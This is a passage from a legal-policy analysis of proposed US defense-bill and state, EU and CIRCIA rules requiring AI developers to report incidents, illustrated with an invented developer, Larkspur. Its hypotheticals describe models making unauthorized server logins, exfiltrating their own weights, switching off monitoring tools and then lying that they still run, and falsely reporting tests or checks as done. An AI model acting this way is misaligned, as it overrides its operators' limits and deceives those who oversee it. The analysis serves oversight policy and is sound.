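S. 5601 would also require companies to disclose concerning behavior in the standing file they submit with a bid. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill, is closely similar. Its contract and research thresholds, 90-day certification and 72-hour notice match The Vanguard USA's account of S. 5601. The committee reported Senate Bill 4784 on June 15, more than three months before Senator Banks introduced S. 5601. Committee staff have been merging it with the other defense bill since September, so its reporting duty for AI suppliers could become law even if S. 5601 never gets a vote.

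The behavior clause in section 1634 is shorter than category F:

| | S. 4656, category F | S. 4784, section 1634 |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability for cyber offense | Listed | Listed |
| Evading safeguards, deception, unauthorized action | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical or biological weapons capability | Listed | Not in the behavior clause |
| Automated research | Listed | Not in the behavior clause |
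| Other behavior | Must pose a significant risk | Must be able to materially affect national security, a Department contract or the Department's work |
| Behavior already disclosed | Exempt | No exemption |
| Deadline | Seven days | 72 hours for an acute national security risk |

Section 1634 is broader in one respect because it refers to contracts. If Larkspur's agent falsely reports that it has tested a payroll program, the Department may receive the program late and full of errors. That could materially affect a contract without posing a significant risk to national security or military operations.

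A separate clause of Section 1634 would require a company to describe the capabilities of its most powerful models that are relevant to defense and national security, along with their material misuse risks, "as determined by the Secretary." This could include knowledge useful for biological weapons, which the behavior clause does not mention. Because this information would go in the company's standing file, most rises in test scores would reach the Department through a regular update. A behavior that presented an acute national security risk would require notice within 72 hours.

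This arrangement fits the distinction between abilities and acts better than category F does, although the drafters also left greater cyber capability in the behavior clause. Under it, section 1634 needs no exemption for earlier disclosures, because the file is itself the disclosure. The drawback is that serious but not acute behavior could go unreported for up to 90 days. The seven-day deadline for worrying conduct that Vincent describes in S. 5601 would prevent so long a delay.

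The Secretary could also use section 1634 to set lighter requirements for less sensitive contracts or less capable models. A model that drafts routine memos would need less scrutiny than one that operates on a classified network. The Secretary could require a company such as Harrow Systems, the invented contractor that builds on Larkspur's model, to obtain test results from Larkspur, though Harrow might have little power to make Larkspur provide them.

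Section 1634 expressly requires the regulations to cover concerning model behavior, and that specific requirement should outweigh the section's general statement of purpose. Lawyers could still find another reason to dispute the behavior clause, because the section's heading refers to insider threats and its stated purpose is to protect the Department from risks "arising from the security practices" of contractors. A model that deceives its user is not an insider in the usual sense, and its behavior may have nothing to do with the company's security.

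### Findings from a test laboratory

Neither category F nor the behavior clause in section 1634 excludes model behavior during tests. S. 4656 suggests that such behavior is included, because a report must identify the "training, fine-tuning, evaluation, or deployment environment affected." A company could therefore have to report something a model did only in a simulation. Three invented tests at Larkspur show what such findings might look like and how far they can support a report.

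In one test, Larkspur builds a copy of an office network and tells an agent to update two servers and leave a third alone. In six of 400 runs, or 1.5 percent, the agent logs in to the third server. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half a percent to a little over 3 percent. The test involves no real servers, and the agent may behave differently on a real network. But if the Department gave it 10,000 similar tasks and it behaved as it did in the test, it would make about 150 unauthorized logins.

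Category F should require a report of this finding if the Department uses the agent, or plans to use it, for that kind of work. The agent took an unauthorized autonomous action, and a reasonable person would probably consider the risk material. If the agent is an early prototype that Larkspur has abandoned, the finding still fits the wording of the list, but the Department would have little use for the report.

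In another test, Larkspur asks a model 200 written questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory. The model answers 150 correctly, while human specialists average 110. Some of the knowledge could help someone make a weapon, but the test does not show that a beginner could follow the advice, obtain the materials or do the work by hand. Larkspur would probably still have to report the result, unless it had already disclosed something similar, because Category F refers to "capabilities related to" such weapons and does not require an increase. If the Department already had results from an earlier model that answered 149 questions correctly, a second report would add almost no information.

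Larkspur may have tested that model without its safeguards. Developers often do this to measure what the underlying model could do if someone got past its filters. A customer who receives the model with working filters may never see the answers it gave in such a test. The unfiltered result still matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. A useful report would specify which version Larkspur tested and ideally give results for both.

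In the third test, Larkspur runs a model 300 times in situations where it could bypass a safeguard to finish a task sooner. The model never does, so Larkspur has no behavior to report. Yet if the true rate were 1 percent, a set of 300 runs would still include no bypass about one time in 20. The result can therefore support a claim that the behavior is rare in the conditions tested, but not that it never occurs.

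These examples also show why the Department would learn very little from a bare description such as "unauthorized access in testing." It would need to know what the model was supposed to do, how many runs there were, how often the behavior occurred, which safeguards were on, and how closely the test resembled military use. The bill requires a description of the incident and an assessment of its effect on the Department, but does not expressly require the number of runs.

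### Why the Department might want to know

A model can cause harm without an intruder. If an agent on a military network shuts down a slow server on its own to finish its task sooner, and that server routes medical supplies, the result is much the same as if an attacker had shut it down. A law that covered only theft and tampering would require a report only if an attacker did it.

The developer may also be the only one who knows about a problem, because it has seen earlier versions of the model, watched it during training and tested it with different safeguards. The Department usually receives a finished product and may use it for months before it happens to create the conditions in which the problem appears.

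Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has made a similar argument for reporting to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that he described his bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, as an early-warning mechanism for dangerous or unexpected behavior in advanced AI. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight, among other incidents.

The sponsors of the military bills have argued less directly for the behavior clause. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place," with possibly catastrophic consequences for national security. That concern could easily include a model's own behavior. Banks told Vincent he wanted better reporting so that the Pentagon could stop insider threats. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, describes the notification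 requirement in the committee's bill as covering attempts to steal or compromise AI models, and does not mention the behavior clause.

The Department should not depend entirely on developers to find problems in their models, but developers' reports would still be useful if it tested the models itself. S. 4656 would require realistic testing before the Department could put AI to certain high-consequence uses, such as support for lethal targeting, and continuous monitoring afterward. That requirement would not apply to every use of AI, and the Department can test better if it knows what to look for. The same part of the bill calls for a record of each application's "known limitations" and "failure modes," some of which only the developer will know.

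### Whether a duty to report would discourage testing

Testers try to provoke bad behavior by putting models under pressure, giving them conflicting instructions and turning safeguards off. A company that tests well could therefore produce a steady flow of findings, most of which it will fix before release. Under S. 4656, each initial report would also lead to a notice to the armed services committees. Members could miss a notice about a real server among the many about simulated ones.

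Supporters could reply that category F covers only materially concerning behavior, and that the reasonable-person test excludes most routine findings. That reply is persuasive for a clumsy lie about 15 skipped checks but weaker for more serious results, because a frontier developer designs its most important tests to find behavior that a reasonable person would consider material.

The greater danger is that companies will test less. The deadline in S. 4656 depends on what the contractor "discovers," and the reporting section does not require testing. Suppose Larkspur and a competitor have models with the same fault, which appears on average once in 2,000 runs. Larkspur runs 20,000 tests and is almost certain to see it. The competitor runs 500 and has about a 22 percent chance of seeing it. The Department may then receive a report about Larkspur's model and none about the competitor's, although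 the models are equally unsafe.

A buyer who treated the number of reports as a measure of danger would punish Larkspur for being careful. Larkspur might respond by cutting its tests or telling staff to keep the results vague. S. 4656 does not protect honest reports, which would give Larkspur another reason to do so.

Companies have reasons to keep testing anyway. A developer must find faults to fix them, and its other customers want reliable models too. A company that had avoided an obvious test would also be in a poor position if its model later failed during a military operation. These incentives are probably strong for common faults that annoy customers. They are less reliable for rare behavior that matters mainly to the military, because a company might pay for testing and reporting but gain few sales in return.

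Section 1634's regular certification would help a little, but a company can't list behavior it has never looked for. For biological risks, the committee's bill would instead require the Department to develop a strategy for testing its own AI, according to Senator Gillibrand's office. A similar requirement for deception and unauthorized action would make the Department less dependent on what each developer chose to investigate.

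Congress could also require suppliers to disclose how many tests they ran, including tests that found nothing. A buyer could then see that Larkspur's one finding came from 20,000 tests and its competitor's clean record came from 500. If the Department also agreed not to treat a report by itself as evidence of poor safety, as its current instructions already require for cyber incident reports, Larkspur would have much less to lose by running another 20,000 tests.

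## Deadlines, the content of a report and who receives it

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would give Larkspur, the invented developer, 72 hours to file an initial report on incidents in categories A to D, which cover theft, foreign attempts, supply-chain compromise and tampering. The deadline would be seven days for a weakness under category E or concerning behavior under category F. Category G, which lets the Secretary of Defense add other incidents, has no stated deadline.

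### What counts as discovery

The 72-hour deadline runs from "the discovery of such covered incident," but the bill doesn't specify whose discovery counts, whereas the seven-day deadline runs from when "the contractor discovers" something. If a cloud provider noticed on Monday that an intruder had copied Larkspur's weights but didn't tell Larkspur until Thursday, the 72-hour rule, read literally, could make the report due the day Larkspur found out. A court would probably reject that reading, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "by the contractor."

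The seven-day rule has a different flaw, which is that it refers to the discovery of "a behavior." That word suits category F but not category E, because an unlocked server is a weakness rather than a behavior. Larkspur could argue that it had no deadline for reporting the server, although the argument is weak because the rule expressly names category E. The wording "behavior or weakness" would be clearer.

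The reasonable-person test prevents a company from delaying the deadline by waiting for an internal review. If a tester sees a model switch off a security log on Tuesday, and any sensible colleague would be alarmed, the seven days start that day, even if Larkspur's review committee won't meet until the end of the month. The company also can't wait until it is certain, because the behavior only has to be "likely to be material."

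### An altered checkpoint, day by day

An invented case set in March 2027 shows how much depends on the meaning of "discovery." In it, S. 4656 is in force and Larkspur's contract contains the reporting clause.

- **Monday, March 1.** A routine check finds that a stored checkpoint no longer matches its original hash.
- **Wednesday, March 3, 2 p.m.** An engineer rules out a failing disk and suspects that someone changed the file.
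- **Tuesday, March 9, 4 p.m.** Access logs confirm that an intruder used a stolen account to change it.
- **Friday, March 19, noon.** Testers establish that a model built from the checkpoint approves faulty aircraft repairs, and Larkspur concludes that the change is material.
- **Thursday, April 8.** Larkspur finishes checking its other checkpoints and finds no more changes.

| If discovery means | The 72 hours start | Initial report due | Notice to Congress due |
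|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | March 3, 2 p.m. | March 6, 2 p.m. | March 13 |
| Confirmation | March 9, 4 p.m. | March 12, 4 p.m. | March 19 |
| A finding of materiality | March 19, noon | March 22, noon | March 29 |

The dates in the last column apply if Larkspur files at the deadline and the Secretary then takes the full seven days allowed to tell Congress.

The earliest and latest reports are about 16 days apart. On March 6, a Saturday, Larkspur could report only that a file had changed, not who had changed it or why. That would still be enough for the Department to postpone an update built from the checkpoint. By March 22 Larkspur could explain nearly everything, but mechanics might already have relied on the model's advice.

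Waiting for a finding of materiality is the hardest position to defend, because category D has no materiality test. It is less clear whether the deadline runs from suspicion or from confirmation. Category D covers an actual alteration, so Larkspur could argue that on March 3 it had discovered only something it could not explain. Category A requires only credible evidence of an attempt, so Larkspur might have to report a suspected theft six days earlier than suspected poisoning.

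The opposite problem arises if "corruption" in category D includes accidents, because a failing disk would then also have been a covered incident. Larkspur would arguably have had something to report on March 1, whatever the cause, and a cautious company would file by March 4. The drafters could settle this by borrowing the words "may have occurred" from the Department's existing cyber clause.

After the initial report, Larkspur must send updates "as material new information becomes available." The confirmed intrusion and the faulty repair advice would both qualify, and the clean result on April 8 probably would too. The bill doesn't set a deadline for updates or require a final report. If the cause had turned out to be a bad disk, an update could have corrected the record, but the armed services committees might already have been told of suspected sabotage.

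### A flaw that exposes weights

Larkspur could face two deadlines for one flaw. If an engineer finds that a test account can download checkpoints, that is credible evidence of a material vulnerability related to the theft of weights, so category A requires a report within 72 hours. It is also a failure of access controls that could permit someone to extract a model, so category E requires a report within seven days.

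The bill has no rule for choosing between the deadlines, but meeting the longer one wouldn't excuse Larkspur for missing the shorter, so Larkspur should plan on 72 hours. Larkspur could object that Congress would hardly have written a seven-day rule for access controls if 72 hours always applied. But even if category A includes the test account, the seven-day rule in category E would still cover plenty of other flaws, such as one that lets a stranger rewrite a system prompt without reaching the weights.

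That gives a company very little time to judge a borderline case. The engineer may need several days to find out whether the account could open the files or only list their names. Moving every unexploited weakness to category E would be simpler. Keeping the shorter deadline for weights makes more sense if the weakness is easy to exploit and the company can't fix it quickly.

### How the Secretary could use category G

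Category G applies only if the Secretary decides that "timely notice is necessary." If the Secretary had to decide this separately for each incident, the Department would need to know of an incident before it could require a report. The Secretary could still use the power to demand a formal account after, for example, a news story about a leak of Larkspur's training methods.

The category would be more useful if the Secretary could also name kinds of incidents in advance, which the wording seems to allow. The Secretary could then require reports of stolen model designs or failed attempts to poison a checkpoint, which other categories may miss.

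The Secretary's guidance must cover "reporting procedures and timelines," so it could set a deadline for category G. Without one, the contract clause would still require Larkspur to report, but the only standard for timing would be the word "timely." The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to announce a decision under category G, and it would be unfair to start a deadline before the company knew of the decision.

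### The deadlines in S. 5601 and section 1501

S. 5601 would set a 72-hour deadline for a narrower group of events. The Vanguard USA reports that the deadline applies to "any information, incident or development" that presents an acute national security risk. "Information" and "development" could include a credible warning that a foreign service was recruiting an employee, before anything had happened to a model. But the risk must be acute, so the flaw in Larkspur's test account might not qualify if an engineer fixed it within an hour.

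The Vanguard USA also describes the period as 72 hours from the incident. This probably means 72 hours from discovering it, since intrusions often go unnoticed for longer than that. Less urgent matters might have the longer deadline that Vincent describes.

Section 1501 in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require only "prompt reporting," with no fixed deadline. That flexibility suits a program that covers both a canceled fuel order and a failed weapon test, because a 72-hour deadline would be too long for some events and needlessly short for others. But it also leaves unclear when a report is late. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes a more basic uncertainty about who would have to report at all.

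### What a report must contain

Every report under S. 4656 must cover the following, as far as the company knows at the time:

- what happened, when it happened and when someone discovered it;
- the model, system or working environment affected;
- the actual or suspected method;
- whether anyone reached, changed or took weights, training data, system prompts, source code, evaluation data, safety systems or software dependencies;
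- the actual or possible effect on the Department's missions, users, systems, operations or decisions;
- what the company has done to contain, fix or investigate the incident;
- whether the company has told any other federal agency;
- anything else the Secretary considers appropriate.

On March 6 Larkspur could name the checkpoint and describe the failed check, but it could write little more than "unknown" for the method. It would also struggle to describe the effect on military missions, because it may not know which units use its model, particularly on a classified network. The Department can often answer that part better. Much of the list is also written for attacks, so for concerning behavior under category F, the Secretary would have to use the last item to ask for test conditions and failure rates.

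Unlike the existing cyber clause, the reporting section of S. 4656 doesn't require Larkspur to keep the evidence. Larkspur could report the altered checkpoint on Saturday and delete it on Sunday, and the Department would then be unable to check Larkspur's account of what the change did. Section 1501 would come closer to solving this because its program must include a way to get and share relevant logs, system data and model information, though that would help only if the logs still existed.

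### Who receives the report

Larkspur would send its initial report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Secretary must then pass reports to:

- the contracting officer for Larkspur's contract;
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Department's Chief Information Officer;
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment;
- the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center;
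- the Commander of US Cyber Command.

The Secretary may add other offices and agencies. The Department's Cyber Crime Center is not on the fixed list, and neither is the FBI.

The bill doesn't set a deadline for passing reports on. The Secretary could inform Congress within seven days and still not have sent the report to Cyber Command. The reporting section also doesn't make any recipient responsible for deciding whether troops should stop using the model. With so many offices reading the same report, each could reasonably assume that another was handling it.

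Section 1501 is stronger on this point. One official would receive the reports and sort them by whether they needed a local, program-level or Department-wide response. In a Department-wide case, the Secretary must require a written plan to correct the problem and a check that any fixes in it are in place "before continued operational use." If the altered checkpoint were within the program's scope and serious enough, somebody would have to confirm the repair before mechanics kept using the model.

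A single theft could still require several reports. S. 4656 leaves other reporting duties unchanged, so if an intruder took both model weights and marked defense documents, the developer would have to send one report to the Under Secretary and another through the existing cyber portal, perhaps with the same 72-hour deadline. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would add a "centralized incident reporting repository" for autonomous weapons and AI, according to the committee's summary. The same bill would make the Chief Information Officer's job part of a new under secretary's post. Congress would help companies by choosing one place to send reports and requiring the Department to share them.

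### The notice to Congress

The Secretary would have seven days after receiving an initial report to notify the House and Senate armed services committees. Congress might therefore not learn of a suspected theft until ten days after its discovery, or of concerning behavior until 14 days after. The notice would have to include a summary, the dates, the affected model or system, the suspected method, the possible effect on the Department and any response. The Secretary would have to send the committees any material new information later.

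The provision mistakenly refers to an initial report "under subsection (b)," which is about guidance. Companies file their reports under subsection (c), so under a literal reading, Larkspur's report might never start the seven-day period.

The mistake probably wouldn't defeat the requirement. Only subsection (c) creates initial reports, so a court could easily see what Congress meant. The Secretary must also notify Congress after the Department discovers a covered incident, which it could do by reading Larkspur's report. But a Secretary who preferred not to tell Congress could use the mistake as an excuse, and changing one letter would prevent that.

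Congress would learn of incidents much later under section 1501, through annual reports from the Secretary from 2027 to 2031. Each would give the number of incident reports, the main trends and the corrective action. Annual reports would be better for spotting a fault that recurs across many programs, but much too slow for responding to a stolen model.

### What guidance could settle in 90 days

The Secretary's guidance, due 90 days after enactment, must include examples of covered incidents and factors for judging materiality. New contracts must include the reporting clause from the 30th day after enactment, so a company that signed then could owe reports for 60 days before it saw an official example. During that time, the seven-day deadline would depend on the reasonable-person test alone.

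The guidance would have the most effect on categories E and F, because the bill makes the guidance part of the test for the seven-day deadline. A list of measured behaviors, with thresholds, could settle many disputes in advance. The Secretary could also define when discovery starts, for example when a company's security team first has reasonable grounds to suspect a covered incident. Larkspur would then know that it had until March 6.

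But the guidance couldn't give a company ten days to report a theft or take tampering with a research model out of category D, because the statute fixes both the deadline and what the category covers. The bill also doesn't promise that a company that follows the guidance will be safe from penalties, although one stated aim is to support "good-faith compliance." Following the Department's written advice would still be a strong defense if the Department later complained.

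The Secretary must consult the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the director of the National Security Agency's AI center, but does not have to consult the companies. That is a weakness, because developers know how often their alarms are false. Representative Jackson's amendment, in the House Rules Committee text, would at least expressly allow the Secretary to consult contractors on its voluntary guidance. Representative Moran's civilian bill would require the Commerce Department to consult developers on its reporting thresholds, according to the Gladewater Mirror.

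### Protecting the information and the company

S. 4656 would require the Secretary to set up procedures for handling reports, including ways to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. An attacker who obtained a report on an unfixed flaw would know where to look. The bill sets no deadline for the procedures, so the first reports could arrive before the procedures are in place. It also preserves legal privilege, so Larkspur wouldn't have to hand over confidential advice from its lawyers.

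The Department can use a report against the company that sent it, even if the report is kept secret. The recipients include the contracting officer, who manages Larkspur's contract and may influence whether Larkspur gets another. S. 4656 doesn't protect honest reports.

Section 1501 would let service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors report in good faith through a "protected disclosure process." The Department could not retaliate against them through their contracts, their jobs or any other means "on the basis of that report alone."

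Wiley warns that the word "alone" may make this protection weaker than contractors hope. If Larkspur reported the stolen account, the Department couldn't cancel the contract simply because Larkspur had reported it. But it could inspect Larkspur's systems, find that the company had skipped a required login check, and cancel for that reason.

Some such limit is necessary, because otherwise a company could escape the consequences of any breach of contract by reporting it first. But the Department's motive is hard to prove, since an official who resents a report will usually be able to find another fault. Companies would be better protected if the Department had to show that it would have taken the same action without the report. Wiley also suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if doing so brings broad reporting duties, and weak protection would make them more likely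 to hesitate.

### What would make a company report

The reporting section of S. 4656 sets no fine or other penalty. A company that failed to report an incident would break its contract, so the Department could use ordinary remedies such as withholding payment, declining to renew or ending the contract. For prototype deals outside the normal procurement rules, the remedies would depend more on what the parties had agreed.

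The threat of ending a contract is weaker against one of the few suppliers of frontier models on classified networks than against a company the Department can easily replace, because the military would lose a tool it relies on. A smaller penalty might work better. Congress could, for instance, let the Department withhold a fixed share of each payment until the company submits an overdue report.

A company can also be liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly submits false claims for government money. The Act allows damages of up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If Larkspur hid the altered checkpoint and sent a $2 million invoice on April 1, the government could argue that the invoice falsely implied that Larkspur had met its contract terms.

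The government would have to prove that Larkspur knew about the failure, deliberately avoided learning of it or recklessly ignored it, and that the failure was material to payment. Materiality would be plausible if the hidden change led a model to approve unsafe repairs, but much less so if Larkspur filed a day late over a harmless test account. The case would also weaken if the Department had known of similar failures and paid anyway. The regular certification in S. 5601 would help prosecutors, because a signed statement that the file is complete is easier to prove false than a claim that an invoice only implies.

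Companies already have some reason to take this risk seriously. Freshfields reports a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted security requirements in defense contracts but didn't do enough to comply. Those cases concerned cybersecurity and don't prove that a court would treat an unreported change in an AI model the same way. But the National Law Review lists failing to disclose "known limitations or reliability issues" among the common false-claims risks in defense AI work. It says claims about a model's abilities in proposals and progress reports can also lead to a false-claims case.

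A prompt report would usually help Larkspur here, because the Department could hardly accuse it of hiding a fault it had described in writing. But the report would also prove what Larkspur knew in March. If Larkspur then described the model as fully reliable in a June progress report, prosecutors could use the earlier report to show that it knew about the fault.

### What employees could add

All of these remedies depend on somebody finding out that a company failed to report an incident. If the incident involves copied weights or a finding from an internal test, the person who finds out will often be an employee. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, so an analyst at Larkspur could have a financial reason to come forward. But a lawsuit takes a long time, so it is a poor way to warn the Department that a model currently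 in use is unsafe.

Section 1501 would give her a quicker channel, but only for an incident or vulnerability within the House definitions, which may not cover the theft of weights from a commercial cluster. Its ban on punishment also appears to restrain only the Department, because it ends with the words "otherwise retaliated against by the Department." Larkspur could still dismiss her unless another law stopped it. Federal law already protects defense contractors' employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law related to a contract, but she might have to argue that a missed report qualifies.

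The Senate committee's defense bill would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, study whistleblower protections in the Department and review its use of nondisclosure agreements. The study could lead to better rules for the Department's own staff, but it wouldn't give Larkspur's analyst any new rights. Congress could fix this directly by adding a sentence to S. 4656 that forbids a covered contractor from punishing anyone who reports a suspected covered incident to the Department in good faith.

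## What other AI and cyber incident laws require

A frontier developer can have a reporting duty even without a defense contract. Three US states have passed laws on serious AI incidents, the European Union has its own rules, and a US rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is nearly final. Most of these would apply to Larkspur, the hypothetical developer. But if someone stole the weights of Larkspur's best model and nobody was hurt, none of the three state laws would normally require a report.

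### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 came first. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the reporting duty applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The company must report a "critical safety incident," which means any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
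- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in some circumstances.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

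New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

The starting date in Illinois is less clear. Digital Policy Alert gives January 1, 2027 for all of the state's SB 315, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read to mean that incident reporting starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the 2028 date in its section on safety frameworks and audits but not in its section on incidents, so a careful developer would prepare to report incidents from 2027.

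The laws can reach military uses too. They exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, but they list loss of control separately, without that exclusion. If Larkspur's model escaped control on a military network and injured a mechanic, Larkspur would seem to have to report it to California. Larkspur might not know about the injury, though, and it couldn't put classified details in the report.

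### The European rules and CIRCIA

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. The Act exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes, but it would still cover Larkspur if the company sold the same model to European businesses.

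The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, adds fixed reporting deadlines, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. It is debatable whether a theft that has harmed nobody is a serious incident under the Act itself, but a company that has signed the code would be unwise not to report one.

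The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a cybersecurity law rather than an AI law, directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber defense agency, to write a reporting rule for companies in 16 sectors, including information technology and the defense industrial base. The proposed rule also covers defense contractors that already report under clause 252.204-7012, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

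The proposed CIRCIA rule would apply to an incident that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it. The incident must also be substantial, for example because it involves a serious loss of confidentiality. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a company would have 72 hours to report such an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

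CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, but CISA could still change what triggers a report or which companies the rule covers.

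| Law | Event covered | Harm required | Attempts covered | Model behavior covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Only attempted deception | Harmful loss of control; some deception | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
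| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | Yes in the Act; the code also lists cybersecurity breaches | No | If it leads to a serious incident | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | AI Office |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Substantial cyber incident | No injury, but actual danger to systems or information | No | Only if it endangers systems or information | 72 hours | CISA |

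If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Theft with and without an injury

The state laws require a report of stolen weights only after the theft has harmed the public, while S. 4656 counts the theft itself as an incident. The states' approach excludes trivial cases, such as brief unauthorized access to an obsolete chatbot's weights. It also spares a state emergency office reports of thefts it could do little to investigate.

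But a developer would struggle to find out whether a theft has hurt anyone, because the thief runs the stolen model where the developer can't see how it is used. If a criminal uses the model to plan an attack, the police may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model, so the injury did not "result" from the theft. A state may therefore never get a report of a theft that did lead to an injury.

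A theft might count without an injury in one case. Suppose Larkspur's model sends out its own weights, worth $2 billion. The model has escaped its developer's control, and the laws define property to include intangible property, so this could be a catastrophic risk that has come true. But Larkspur still has its own copy and might deny that it has lost any property. A fall in its share value wouldn't count, because New York's law excludes the loss of equity value and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so does California's. If a human thief took the same files, the theft wouldn't count on this basis, because the model itself would have done nothing.

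A federal proposal would remove the injury condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June 2 discussion draft that names Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its definition of a critical safety incident uses the states' wording on model weights but omits "results in death or bodily injury." Loss of control would also count without an injury.

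The draft goes further by including any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures." Read literally, this could cover a single jailbreak that produced mildly offensive text. Adding the word "material," as in category E of S. 4656, could exclude such cases. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so its definition might replace the states' definitions.

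### Deception in a test

The laws also differ on what a developer must report from its own tests. Category F of S. 4656 has no exception for testing, while the state laws exclude deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."

Three hypothetical cases show which incidents are reportable. In each, Larkspur's model switches off a monitoring tool and then falsely reports that the tool is still running.

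- Testers have set up a closed environment to see whether the model will do exactly this. The state laws don't require a report.
- Testers are measuring how well the model writes code, and the deception surprises them. This is an evaluation, but nobody designed it to elicit deception, so the exception doesn't apply.
- The model is doing ordinary work for Larkspur's engineers. The exception doesn't apply here either.

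In the second and third cases, Larkspur must report only if the behavior demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk." The definition covers a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert controls, even if the controls hold. Deception is therefore the only part of the state definition that can lead to a warning before anyone is hurt.

The exception lets a developer test thoroughly for deception without having to report each instance it finds, so it has less reason to cut back on testing. But the best evidence may stay inside the company, because rare behaviors often first appear in deliberate tests. Some of this evidence can still reach the state more slowly under the state laws, which require a large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, to submit a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

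The words "against the frontier developer" are a bigger limit for the Department of Defense. If Larkspur's model lied to a military user about whether it had checked an aircraft part, the deception would be against the customer, so the state laws would not cover it unless it caused harm in one of the other listed ways. Category F could cover it.

### One theft under each law

Suppose that on Wednesday, June 9, 2027, at 10 a.m., Larkspur's logs show that an intruder has copied the complete weights of its best model from a commercial cluster. The cluster holds no defense information. The Department uses the model, European businesses can buy it, and Larkspur has signed the EU code. Nobody knows of any injury. Suppose also that S. 4656 has become law, the Secretary has designated the model, and the CIRCIA rule is in effect as proposed.

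| Law | Report required | Due |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Yes | June 12, 10 a.m. |
| CIRCIA | Very likely, as a substantial loss of confidentiality | June 12, 10 a.m. |
| EU code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | June 14 |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | None |
| Clause 252.204-7012 | No | None |

Under CIRCIA, the federal government could therefore learn of stolen weights even if Congress never passes S. 4656, although the report would go to CISA rather than the Department. But neither CIRCIA nor S. 4656 was in force in early December 2026. If the theft had happened then, Larkspur would have had to make only one of the reports in the table, the European one.

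On Monday, November 8, police tell Larkspur that criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital's network and that a patient died as a result. The attack software contains odd phrases that Larkspur's model often produces. On November 29, the police find the stolen weights on a seized computer and confirm that the criminals used them.

The states' deadlines now depend on how sure Larkspur must be that an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has. If the odd phrases are enough to support that belief, Larkspur must report by November 11. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, Larkspur has until December 14, more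 than a month after its New York deadline and six months after the theft.

New York's wording is the better model for S. 4656, which doesn't define discovery. It would stop a company from waiting for proof before reporting, but let it ignore an alarm it has no good reason to believe.

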